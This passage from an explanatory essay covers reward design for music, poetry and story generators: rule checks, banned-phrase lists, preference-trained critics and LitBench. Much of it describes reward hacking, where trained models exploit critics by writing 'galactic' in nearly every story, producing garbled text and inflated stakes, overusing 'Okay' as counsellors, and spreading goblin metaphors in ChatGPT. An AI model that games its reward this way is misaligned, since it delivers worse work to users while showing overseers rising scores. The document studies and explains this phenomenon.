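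Newer methods are still sensitive to how the parts of the reward are weighted. Liu and Tang trained a language model to write tunes that met stated requirements. Partial credit made up 70% of the reward, and a bonus for meeting every requirement made up the other 30%. The trained model met every requirement on 58.0% of their test items, compared with 50.2% for an even split, 55.3% for partial credit alone and 54.5% for the bonus alone. Oddly, the even split did worse than either extreme, though each result comes from one training run, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, nobody could have worked out the best split from musical principles.

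A generator can also meet a threshold without doing what the designer intended. Mira and colleagues saw this with the motif rule, which in their version requires three different pitches in a stretch of eight sixteenth notes. A network trained only on the dance tunes wrote almost nothing but fast notes, which pack more pitches into each stretch, so 79% of its notes counted as part of a motif, compared with 23% for a network trained on a general collection. Before any reward training, the fast-note network had the highest average compliance with Sequence Tutor's rules, but the musicologist gave it the lowest rating of all the networks, 1.15 out of 5.

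Liu and Tang's check for musical form has a similar sharp cutoff. In a tune with the form AABA, the A sections must match note for note and the B section must be different, so the check passes a B section that changes a single note but fails an A section that returns with a tasteful variation. A tune that plays one section four times still gets 0.7 of the points for form, because it has all the required repetition and lacks only the contrast. Their trained model met the full requirement on 96.7% of the items in the form test, so it did not exploit the partial credit, but that figure doesn't show how different its B sections were.

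Rules also tend to fit one style. The first line of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" breaks Sequence Tutor's rule about the highest note, because both syllables of "little" are sung on it. Franklin's jazz program gave its worst mark, −1, to a particular note over a common type of chord. The network had learned three Sonny Rollins tunes, and all three use that note heavily, once over that type of chord.

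Mira and colleagues measured how much using the wrong style's rules hurt the music. They started with a network trained on general music and then on the Galician dance. The musicologist rated five pieces from each version on melody, rhythm, structure and fit with the dance. The average rating was 1.90 before training on any rules, 1.70 after training on Sequence Tutor's rules and 3.20 after training on rules written for the dance. It was 1.95 after training on both sets, excluding two of Sequence Tutor's rules that contradicted the style.

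Music generated with the combined rules followed the dance rules better than music generated with the dance rules alone, but the musicologist liked it much less. The researchers suspect that Sequence Tutor's rules were too strict and made the network forget patterns it had learned from real music. One listener and five pieces per version are weak evidence, but a fall in rating from 3.20 to 1.95 is large.

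Finally, the code may not match the rule people think they wrote. Sequence Tutor's stated rule is that a melody should begin on the tonic. Mira and colleagues found that the code gave points only when the tonic was the first event, so a melody that opened with a short rest and then played the tonic got no points.

### The case for writing rules anyway

People found many of these faults because they could read the rules. Mira and colleagues identified the two rules that didn't suit the dance and removed them. They could also connect a high motif score to fast notes because they knew what the rule counted.

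Designers can also test rules before training. Liu and Tang constructed 32 short scores with known properties, and their checks classified all of them correctly. They then took a tune that met every requirement and made six copies, each altered to break one requirement. Each copy failed only the corresponding check. They also found a loophole in their text notation, where a tune begins with a line that names its key. A generator can write "D minor" there whatever notes follow, so their check also analyses the notes. It accepts either the requested key or its relative, the major or minor key with the same basic set of notes, because the analysis is too unreliable for a stricter test.

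Jaques and colleagues also argue that a critic trained on examples can learn their hidden biases, and they cite research that found racial and gender biases in language models trained on ordinary text. Rules let people add knowledge that the data lack. This seems right, but rules have biases too. A textbook on eighteenth-century counterpoint describes one tradition's taste, and a network trained on its rules will favour that taste in every tune.

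Rules are probably most useful when data are scarce. Mira and colleagues could find only 496 files of Galician dance tunes. The network they trained on those files alone had the lowest rating, 1.15, but training on the dance rules raised it to 2.40. The largest gain was in structure, which went from 1.0 to 3.4. Many of the dances follow the plan AABBAA. A musicologist can describe this plan in one line, but a network that predicts one note at a time struggles to learn it from a few hundred tunes.

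Rules also work well against gross failures. *Sequence Tutor* removed nearly all the excessive repetition with one penalty. In *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025), a language model asked for a poem about a curious cat mostly wrote out its deliberations instead. After training on requirements such as the title, the number of sentences and the punctuation, it wrote a short poem that met them.

### Rules for verse

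Hand-written rules work better for verse than for melody, because many poetic forms have conventions that a program can check. The designer still has to decide what happens when a poem breaks one.

One option is to have the generator try again when its output fails a check. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026), a language model writes a poem in Greek, and a program compares each pair of rhyming words by the rules of Greek pronunciation. If the program finds errors, it sends the model a list of them, and the model tries again. After 15 failures, the system returns the poem with a warning.

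Another option is to enforce some rules and relax others. *Jiuge-Tuiqiao* (2026), a system for revising classical Chinese poems, rejects any version with the wrong number of lines or characters or a faulty rhyme. It prefers versions with at most two mismatches in the traditional tone pattern, but returns worse ones, with a warning, if it can't find enough. When the rules conflict, the system relaxes the tone pattern, so it wouldn't suit a designer who cares more about tone than rhyme.

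A program can also turn the rules into a reward. *LyriCAR* (2025) trains a model to translate song lyrics so that people can sing them to the original tune. One part of its reward depends on how far the syllable count is from the target. Another is the average similarity between the endings of neighbouring lines. This suits lyrics in which each line rhymes with the next, but an ABAB verse would score poorly, and ending every line with the same word would presumably score very well. The system also uses a language model to score the quality of the text, since a translation could have the right syllable count and rhymes and still be nonsense.

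A program can pass a test of haiku form without any representation of what the words mean. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) uses haiku as a puzzle to test how well a program learns from feedback. The program has to discover that the three lines need five, seven and five syllables. To write a line, it sorts words by their number of syllables and draws enough of them to reach the total. The test is fine for a puzzle, but as a reward for poetry it would give full marks to any list of words with the right syllable counts.

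*Shaer* (2026), a system for writing Arabic poetry, measures form and quality separately for this reason. It has individual measures for metre, rhyme and length, and uses three language models to judge meaning, fluency, coherence and "poeticness", with a human assessment as a further check. Even its measure of metre comes from a neural network trained to recognise Arabic metres rather than from a hand-written rule, so a generator trained against it could exploit the network's mistakes as well as the gaps in the rules.

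### Lists of overused phrases

Prose has fewer conventions to check, and rules for it often describe what to avoid. Anyone who reads much machine-written fiction will recognise voices "barely above a whisper" and heroines named Elara. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built lists of such habits by counting. They generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from a model and compared how often each word or phrase appeared there and in human text:

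$$\rho(p)=\frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model and people use the phrase $p$ equally often. For Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the ratio for "Elara" was 85,513, partly because people rarely write the name. The words "heart", "hammered" and "ribs" appeared together 1,192 times as often as in human writing. Different families of models overuse different phrases, so each family needs its own list.

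A list of banned phrases is a set of rules for prose that a person can check by hand, though Paech and colleagues used the lists to block phrases and construct training examples, not to score whole stories. The way a system enforces the list strongly affects the quality of the text. The crudest method forbids the first fragment of each banned phrase. Language models build words from fragments, so if a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" also bans every other word that begins with the fragment "cat". With 8,000 patterns banned this way, the writing score fell to 28 out of 100, from about 68 without a ban, and the text became repetitive and incoherent.

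Their better method waits until the model has written a complete banned phrase, then goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first fragment and chooses again. The ban can be partial. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list and someone asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. A mild ban reduces "tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times as likely as "mural", so the system lets the word through. A complete ban would keep the model from naming the essay's subject. This method removed every listed phrase without lowering the writing score, but it slowed the model by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list.

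To avoid that delay, the researchers also trained the model to avoid the phrases itself. At each place where a banned phrase began, they taught it to prefer several alternatives to the phrase's first fragment. This removed 83% to 92% of the listed phrases from Gemma's writing, and the writing score barely changed. The training stops favoring an alternative once it is comfortably ahead of the banned fragment. When the researchers removed that limit in a test, suppression rose from 84.5% to 98.2%, but the writing score fell from 67.9 to 19.6. A designer who counted only banned phrases would have chosen the version with the much lower writing score.

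GPT-5 assigned those writing scores, and Paech and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with human readers. The drop from 67.9 to 19.6 probably reflects a real loss of quality, but the differences between the better methods are small, and people might score those methods differently.

The lists have some of the same faults as rules for melody. They omit clichés that are too rare in the sample to count, and a story can avoid every listed phrase and still be dull. Models can also get around a ban by slightly changing a banned word's spelling or using a related form, as they did in earlier translation work that Paech and colleagues cite. A phrase can look overused only because the human sample contains too little of the kind of writing where it is normal, so a list could suppress a dialect or a minority style. Paech and colleagues suggest that someone read the list before using it and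 remove entries that don't belong, which is practical because the list consists of ordinary words.

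## Training a critic from examples or from people's choices

A critic trained on data can learn patterns that hand-written rules miss because nobody has described them, such as whatever makes a Bach duet sound like Bach. Designers can train the critic on finished works alone, or add people's choices between works.

### Critics trained on examples

The simplest critic is a network trained to predict notes, which is what most melody generators already are. The designer keeps a copy fixed and rewards the generator for choosing notes that the copy rates as probable, as Jaques and colleagues did with Sequence Tutor's reference model. A critic scores a tune after it is finished, so it can also use information that the generator lacks. *RL-Duet* (Jiang, Jin and colleagues, 2020) trained some of its critics to predict a few hidden notes from the notes on both sides.

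This score measures how typical each note is of the collection, but maximizing it produces atypical tunes. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to repeating the current note and 0.1 to each of four other notes. An eight-note tune drawn from these probabilities changes note about three times on average, yet the most probable tune never changes note. Its seven repeats have a probability of $0.6^7\approx0.028$, while any particular tune with three changes has a probability of $0.6^4\times0.1^3\approx0.00013$, about 216 times lower. Jiang and colleagues saw this effect in practice. Their network predicted the next note in Bach's duets correctly 83.75% of the time, but its music was flat and repetitive when it composed by always taking the most probable note.

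A matching critic scores how well two parts go together. Wu, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Accompaniment with ReaLchords*, wanted a program that could play chords under a live melody. They had about 38,000 melodies with chords but no ratings, so they made their own right and wrong answers. A melody with its own chords counted as a match, and a melody with chords from another song counted as a mismatch. One network turns the melody into a list of numbers $u$, and another turns the chords into a list $v$ of the same length. Training pulls the lists together for matches and pushes them apart for mismatches, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

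$$r=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A reward of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction. The researchers also trained a critic that takes the melody and chords together and outputs the probability that they belong to the same song.

Ten musicians compared eight-second clips from four versions of the system, and the critics' average scores mostly agreed with the musicians' preferences. But four versions are very few, and a critic that ranks systems correctly may still rank two accompaniments to the same melody poorly. The training data also contained no examples of chords that fit but are dull. The researchers had to add hand-written penalties for holding a chord too long, falling silent and stopping early.

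A discriminator is trained to tell human-made works from generated ones. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained one on chord sequences alone, and used it to keep a live accompanist's chords varied. If $D(y)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that sequence $y$ came from the human collection, the reward is

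$$R(y)=-\log\bigl(1-D(y)\bigr)$$

An estimate of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.11, an estimate of 0.5 gives 0.69, and an estimate of 0.99 gives 4.61. The discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest output, so a trick that once raised the reward may stop working. But if the discriminator becomes too good at spotting generated output, every output gets a reward near zero and the generator has little to learn from. After a warm-up, the researchers therefore updated the discriminator only when the generator's recent average reward was above 1, which corresponds to an estimate of about 0.63.

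A little algebra shows what this reward favours. If people produce $y$ with probability $p_h(y)$ and the generator produces it with probability $p_g(y)$, and the discriminator sees equal numbers of each, the best possible estimate is $p_h/(p_h+p_g)$. Substituting that into the reward gives

$$R(y)=\log\left(1+\frac{p_h(y)}{p_g(y)}\right)$$

The reward is high for sequences that people write more often than the generator does. If the generator matched the collection perfectly, every sequence would get a reward of $\log 2$, about 0.69, whether it was good or bad.

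The three critics measure whether a piece is typical, whether its parts fit together and whether it looks human-made, but not whether it is good. A dull hymn from the training collection, with its original chords, could score well on all three. Training only on admired works helps somewhat, but the critic then learns whatever those works have in common, including features they share with ordinary ones. To learn what makes some works better than others, it needs both admired and ordinary works, and someone's judgement of which are which.

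### From choices to a score

The usual way to collect that judgement is to show people two works and ask which they prefer, so that nobody has to decide what seven out of ten means. The standard way to turn the choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each story a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of a reader choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

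$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\bigl(r(A)-r(B)\bigr)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability $P$ between 0 and 1. A neural network scores each story separately. Training adjusts the network to lower $-\log P$ for the choices that readers made.

Suppose the network gives story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a reader will choose A with probability 0.69. If the reader does choose A, the loss is $-\log 0.69=0.37$. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to 0.31, the probability the model gave to B. With a step size of 0.1, the scores become 1.231 and 0.369, and the predicted probability rises to 0.70. If the reader chooses B instead, the loss is 1.17 and the scores move more than twice as far in the opposite direction. With many readers, the updates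 cancel out when the predicted probability matches the share who chose A. The trained network can then score a story that nobody has rated, and designers use that score as the reward.

Only differences between scores have meaning, because adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A high score predicts that readers will choose a story over lower-scoring ones, but it doesn't show that the story is good. The size of a difference reflects how often readers choose one story over the other, not how much better they think it is. If 60% of readers adore A and the rest slightly prefer B, the difference settles at 0.41. If every reader finds A very slightly better, training keeps widening the difference until something else stops it.

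When votes go in a circle, as Ana, Ben and Cleo's did, the best fit gives all three stories the same score. It then predicts an even split for each pair, although every actual vote was two to one.

### What happens to opposed tastes

Suppose half of a critic's raters love dance tunes and the other half love laments. They compare a fast reel, a slow lament and a pleasant ballad in pairs. The dance lovers rank them reel, ballad, lament, and the lament lovers rank them in reverse. The votes on each pair are evenly split, so all three tunes get the same score, even though every rater has clear preferences.

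If we now add a clumsy copy of the ballad, with a few wrong notes, everyone ranks it just below the original. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the tune in each row to the tune in each column, with a tune compared with itself counted as one half.

| | Reel | Lament | Ballad | Clumsy ballad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reel | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Lament | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
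| Ballad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Clumsy ballad | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The ballad now has the highest average because a bad tune that resembles it joined the pool. It is nobody's favourite and still only ties with the reel and the lament head to head.

This average is the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards a candidate for every rival it beats on each voter's ballot. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry critic ranks works in exactly this order when raters differ in ways that the critic has no information about. They call such differences hidden context. With $\mathcal{A}$ as the set of works and $p(a,b)$ as the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the critic gives $a$ a higher score than another work exactly when $a$ has the higher value of

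$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

So in the example, the critic gives the ballad the highest score, and a generator trained on it would learn to write ballads.

Even a tune that beats every other one head to head can fail to get the highest Borda count, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose three of five listeners rank the reel first, the ballad second and a clumsy copy of the ballad third, while the other two rank the ballad first, the copy second and the reel third. The reel beats each rival three to two. But its Borda count is 0.57 and the ballad's is 0.63, because all five listeners prefer the ballad to the copy.

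The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from the whole pool, and a critic that can give any work any score. Real critics have limited data and share parameters across works, so the match will only be approximate. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters differ only by random noise that affects every work alike, the critic still ranks works by their average value to the raters. Problems arise when raters divide into groups with different tastes. A compromise between those tastes might suit a café that wants background music, but the designer should at least know that the training method produces one.

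Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. A critic trained on their choices gives that information a low score, although it matters a great deal to a few students and barely inconveniences the rest. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. Raters would also have to say how much they liked each work, which brings back the problem of interpreting a score such as seven out of ten.

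They also built a critic that outputs a range of likely scores instead of one. They tested it on chatbot responses; raters had judged some for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The share of variation in scores that the critic attributed to the responses themselves was 0.89 and 0.77 when it trained on each set of judgements alone, but 0.53 when it trained on both. The researchers used the range to avoid responses whose worst likely score was low, which makes sense for harmful advice. A music critic of this kind could flag tunes that some people love and others hate, but the same policy would probably discourage such tunes.

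### LitBench: learning from votes on stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025; revised conference version 2026) applied preference learning to short fiction. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and other users vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired the stories afterwards and treated the one with more votes in each pair as preferred; forum users were not asked to compare two stories.

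Vote counts partly reflect exposure, since an earlier story has more time to collect votes. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the later story had more votes. They required at least ten votes for every story and a gap of at least 25% between the two vote counts. They also dropped very short and very long stories.

Even then, the longer story was preferred in 65% of pairs. The researchers sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter winners were balanced. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

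The filters made a clear difference. A small critic trained without the timing rule never got above about 65% on the test pairs, although it was trained on nine times as many pairs. One trained with the timing rule but without the length correction reached about 70% and usually rated the longer story higher. The filters still leave some weak evidence in the data. A story with 14 votes beats one with 10, and that win counts the same in training as a win by thousands of votes.

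The table shows how often different judges picked the story with more votes. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry critic, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Language model trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Language model trained to explain, then answer | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, untrained | 58% |

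The untrained models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. More recent research on smaller models hasn't closed the gap. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly available critics on LitBench, and they scored between 57% and 70%. The paper's own best critic, whose training data included LitBench pairs, also reached about 70%.

The trained critics' lead over Claude is hard to interpret. They learned from tens of thousands of votes from the same forum, so they may be better at judging stories or just better at predicting how that forum votes.

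It is also unclear whether critics choose better when they reason first. Reasoning lowered accuracy on LitBench, but *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports the opposite for pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. On those pairs, critics that reasoned first chose the preferred text 81.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the usual kind, which outputs only a score. The lower figure suggests that many critics rely heavily on errors and length, and have little else to judge by when two texts match on both.

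### What enters the score unasked

Length is the easiest bias to find because words can be counted. Other biases depend on where the votes came from. Fein and colleagues say that votes can reflect humour, an author's reputation, the time of posting and social dynamics on the site. The 2025 version also cites reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated.

The researchers extracted 32 features from the pairs and fitted a simple model to them to find out what voters preferred. The model predicted the winner 61% of the time. Winning stories more often included a character's inner thoughts, jokes about the story being a story, and witty or darkly humorous dialogue. Losing stories more often had sustained first-person narration or long passages of world-building. When the researchers read 50 pairs themselves, they noticed many twists and punchlines among the winners, including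 a very short story in which a singer bows to thunderous applause and then starts shampooing her hair.

Fein and colleagues take these features as evidence that the votes capture writing quality, and some of the features probably do reflect it. But the strongest feature was first-person narration, which counted against a story. That looks more like a preference among the forum's voters than a fact about fiction, since many great novels have a first-person narrator. Nobody chose this penalty, whereas a designer who wrote it as a rule would have to defend it.

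Familiarity probably affects people's choices too. People who vote after one quick reading may favour the kind of story they already enjoy, and LitBench's filters don't correct for that. The lay readers in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study likewise gave lower ratings to unusual stories. Critics trained on examples have this bias built in, because the probability they assign to a note measures how familiar it is.

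Paying experts removes some of these biases but can introduce others. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had professional screenwriters judge more than 4,000 pairs of stories. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain its own verdict on each pair, and kept the explanations only when it agreed with the screenwriters whichever story came first. About 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, passed. Because expert labels are expensive, the researchers added pairs on which several language models all agreed. The training data therefore mixed the screenwriters' preferences with those the language models share, and those models had often disagreed with the screenwriters. The resulting critic matched human judgements 68% of the time.

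### Why accuracy on held-out pairs isn't enough

Researchers usually test a critic on pairs held out from its training data. A good result shows that the critic can predict choices between works like those it learned from. Reward training pushes the generator toward the works that the critic scores highest, and these differ from the works in the held-out pairs.

Suppose one human-written story in a thousand has a quirk that makes the critic score it far too high. Only about 0.2% of held-out pairs contain such a story, so the flaw can lower the critic's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. But if a generator produces the quirk equally often, the highest-scoring of 1,000 stories has a 63% chance of having it. Reinforcement learning would then make the quirk more common. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on a LitBench critic in *Mitigating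 Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The critic's score kept rising while an outside measure of the writing eventually fell.

A critic can also fail on generated work before any generator is trained against it. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their critic to pick the best and worst of each 64. Online workers preferred the story picked as best only 56.4% of the time. This isn't quite comparable with the 78%, because one worker's choice is noisier than a total of many votes, but the best and worst of 64 should be easier to tell apart than two ordinary stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had scored 73% on the forum's stories, did no better than chance on these pairs.

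The researchers also tested their best critic on five other collections of writing judgements, which consist largely of machine-written text and compare edited drafts. It scored 67% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A more demanding test is to search for the critic's mistakes. Romero and colleagues suggested connecting a trained critic to an evolutionary art program and checking whether the program can find poor pieces that the critic rates highly. People still have to decide which of the results are poor.

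## How generators exploit a trained critic

Training a generator against a critic amounts to the search Romero and colleagues suggested, except that the generator learns to repeat the mistakes it finds.

### How a coincidence becomes a habit

A critic can predict people's choices among existing works by relying on any feature that tends to accompany the preferred work, even one readers didn't care about. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) calls these links spurious correlations and gives the example of critics that associate longer answers with better ones. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for such features in RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. A didactic opening distinguished the preferred answers more than correctness did in the mathematics questions, as did formatted headings in the questions about facts.

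Critics seem to depend heavily on stylistic cues. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a test in which many critics did little better than chance once the testers controlled for style.

Even a weak cue can take over a generator's output. Suppose the voters on a story forum slightly prefer stories set in space, and a critic trained on their votes gives such stories an extra 0.4 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that means a space story wins about 60% of otherwise equal pairs. At first, 1% of the generator's stories are set in space. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning, each update multiplies the odds of a space story by the same factor, so that after $t$ updates

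$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\eta\delta t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of stories set in space, $\delta$ is the extra score and $\eta$ is the size of each training step. With $\delta=0.4$ and $\eta=0.1$, the share rises from 1% to 7% after 50 updates, 36% after 100 and 97% after 200, even though the voters preferred space stories by only three to two.

The share of space stories keeps rising because the critic scores each story separately. It gives the thousandth the same 0.4 points as the first, although any reader would be tired of them by then.

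Training the generator can also push a feature further than any work in the critic's data. If stories with two twists usually beat stories with one, the critic may score a story with nine twists higher still. Readers would find such a story ridiculous, but the critic's data might not contain one.

### The galactic stories

Baldo and colleagues observed both effects when they trained Qwen3.5, a language model with 35 billion parameters, to write stories using scores from a LitBench critic. The critic had been trained on votes from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. At each of 200 training steps, the generator wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, about 100,000 stories in all. Training favoured the stories that the critic scored above the average for their prompt.

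The researchers used a separate writing benchmark to check whether the stories were improving. At intervals during training, the generator wrote 96 stories for it, and another language model, GLM 5.2, scored them on 22 criteria. The benchmark score peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the last step, while the critic's score kept rising.

A four-point fall on one benchmark in one training run is modest evidence by itself, particularly since a language model did the scoring. But some of the changes are visible without a model to judge them. Given 971 prompts that it hadn't seen in training, the trained generator used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt was about.

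This would have been hard to predict from the votes. LitBench's voters tended to mark down long passages of world-building, which would seem to discourage stories about galactic empires. The critic may have learned to give slightly higher scores to large stakes or science fiction, a bias that training then amplified, but Baldo and colleagues don't trace the word to a cause.

Training also changed the reasoning that the generator writes before each story, even though the critic scores only the story. The share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts rose from 1% to 59%. Naming the forum may have helped the generator write stories that the forum's voters like, so that training reinforced the reasoning along with the stories. If so, the generator had learned to write for those voters, which would be a concern for a designer who wanted good stories for other readers.

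### Penalties written during training

Dynalize, Baldo and colleagues' remedy, keeps the critic but subtracts penalties that another language model, GLM 5.2, writes during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 receives 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts, labelled by whether the critic scored them above or below the average for their prompt. It looks for flaws in the stories that scored above average, since the critic already discourages the others. A proposed penalty needs evidence from at least two prompts, and a further check discards it if an existing penalty covers the same flaw.

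A smaller language model then checks every new story against the current list. The reward becomes

$$R_t(y)=C(y)-\lambda\,n_t(y)$$

where $C(y)$ is the critic's score for story $y$, and $n_t(y)$ is the number of flaws in the story that are on the list at step $t$. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so each flaw costs half a point. Suppose the critic gives one story 12 points and another 11, and the first has three listed flaws. Its reward drops to 10.5, and training now favours the second story. A penalty leaves the list when no story in a step triggers it.

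The table compares the two runs. The late averages cover steps 150 to 200.

| Training | Best benchmark score | Late average | Final score | Critic's score, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Critic with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The generator trained with penalties received less reward from the critic than the one trained on the critic alone, but it scored higher on the benchmark. Its final benchmark score was also higher than the other generator's best, so stopping the other run at its peak wouldn't have matched it.

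The comparison has a weakness, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark stories. A generator that avoids those penalties should therefore score well with GLM 5.2 as the judge. When Baldo and colleagues ran the same experiment on a model that acts as a counsellor, two other language models confirmed the advantage, but the researchers didn't repeat that check for stories.

GLM 5.2 wrote 15 penalties for stories, which in order give a rough history of the generator's exploits. By step 10 the generator was writing circular dialogue that sounded deep, and by step 15 some high-scoring stories contained broken words and stray Chinese characters. At step 40 GLM 5.2 added a penalty for inflated stakes, citing a sheep whose existence prevents the destruction of a continent. Later penalties cover villains who convert to the hero's view after one short speech, heroes who start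 worldwide movements, and guilty secrets that turn out to have saved lives.

Two of the penalties were for stories that ran far too long. One of them was added to the list at step 25 and again at step 45. This is surprising because Fein and colleagues had balanced LitBench's pairs for length. But they had also left out very long stories, so the critic may have had little training data on how readers react to a story with several epilogues.

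Garbled text is a fault in almost any story, but other penalties are matters of taste. One applies to stories that interrupt the prose with logs, ledgers and other documents, yet *Dracula* is made up of diaries, letters and a ship's log. GLM 5.2 was instructed to be conservative and leave genuine quality alone, but it also determined what counted as quality. The method therefore replaces some of the forum's taste with a language model's, though a person can read the list and remove entries.

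### Harmless once, tiresome by the thousandth time

The counselling experiment shows why judging one reply at a time misses some of these faults. The critic had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. When Baldo and colleagues trained the generator on this critic alone, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. As they point out, there is nothing wrong with one reply that begins this way. It becomes a problem when a counsellor begins most replies with it, but a psychologist comparing two single replies has no reason to object.

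The penalties didn't prevent the habit of opening with "Okay" from forming. It spread at the same rate with Dynalize, which began to counter it only after a penalty for filler openings was added to the list. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can catch only what already appears in the generator's output.

The penalties are also imprecise, because the model that applies them is given only one reply and its conversation. It deducts half a point for an opening "Okay" even where that is the natural way to begin. A more precise penalty would depend on how common the habit had become across all replies.

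Showing the critic more of the conversation did not stop the generator from exploiting it. The researchers had the generator write up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the critic scored each reply in light of the earlier ones. The critic's score rose while the score on a counselling benchmark first improved and then fell, and several of the old habits returned, including stacking two or more questions in one reply. A critic that sees a whole conversation still can't see what the generator writes in thousands of others, so it can't notice repetition across them.

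### Retraining the critic

Another remedy is to retrain the critic on its mistakes. Baldo and colleagues tried this only for counselling. They made about 15,000 new pairs from replies collected from the training run. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed flaws and a high score from the original critic, while the rejected reply had at least one flaw. They then trained a new critic on these pairs and the roughly 30,000 examples used to train the original.

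A generator trained on the new critic still exploited it. The benchmark score rose and then fell as before, while the critic's score kept climbing. Dynalize produced 15 penalties when run with the new critic, most of them different from the original 20.

Some of the new faults look like overcorrections. Many of the original penalties were for padding, such as long explanations of why an exercise works. The new list includes replies that are too short, such as ending a conversation with the single word "Night." Perhaps the new pairs taught the critic to prefer shorter replies but not to recognize when a reply is too short. Other faults persisted after the retraining, such as asking several questions in one reply.

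Retraining the critic on 15,000 targeted pairs changed which faults a generator could exploit, but it barely changed the critic's accuracy on held-out pairs, which is the usual test. The original critic chose the preferred reply 78.48% of the time and the retrained one 78.61%.

This is one round of retraining on one task, so it doesn't show that retraining never works. Several rounds might leave fewer or milder faults. But each round requires a new critic and a new training run, and the designer can't know in advance how many rounds will be enough.

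### Goblins in ChatGPT

A similar habit appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for them to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

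The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, after GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often. The mentions were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the personality called for playful language, which explains some of the goblins. To find out whether training had added more, OpenAI compared the rewards for answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for answers with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. If creature words had no effect on the reward, we would expect a figure closer to half. The figure measures how consistently these answers scored higher but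 not by how much, though the simplified model above suggests that a small advantage could have been enough to add more goblins.

OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward came from a critic trained on preferences or from a language model following written instructions. In either case, it was meant to encourage playfulness. Creature metaphors often accompany playful writing, and the reward didn't separate the two, so it also rewarded mentions of goblins, which nobody had intended.

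The habit then spread beyond the setting where OpenAI had rewarded it. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop. The generator wrote more goblins, some of its answers became examples for later training, and the next model learned from those examples that goblins were normal. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

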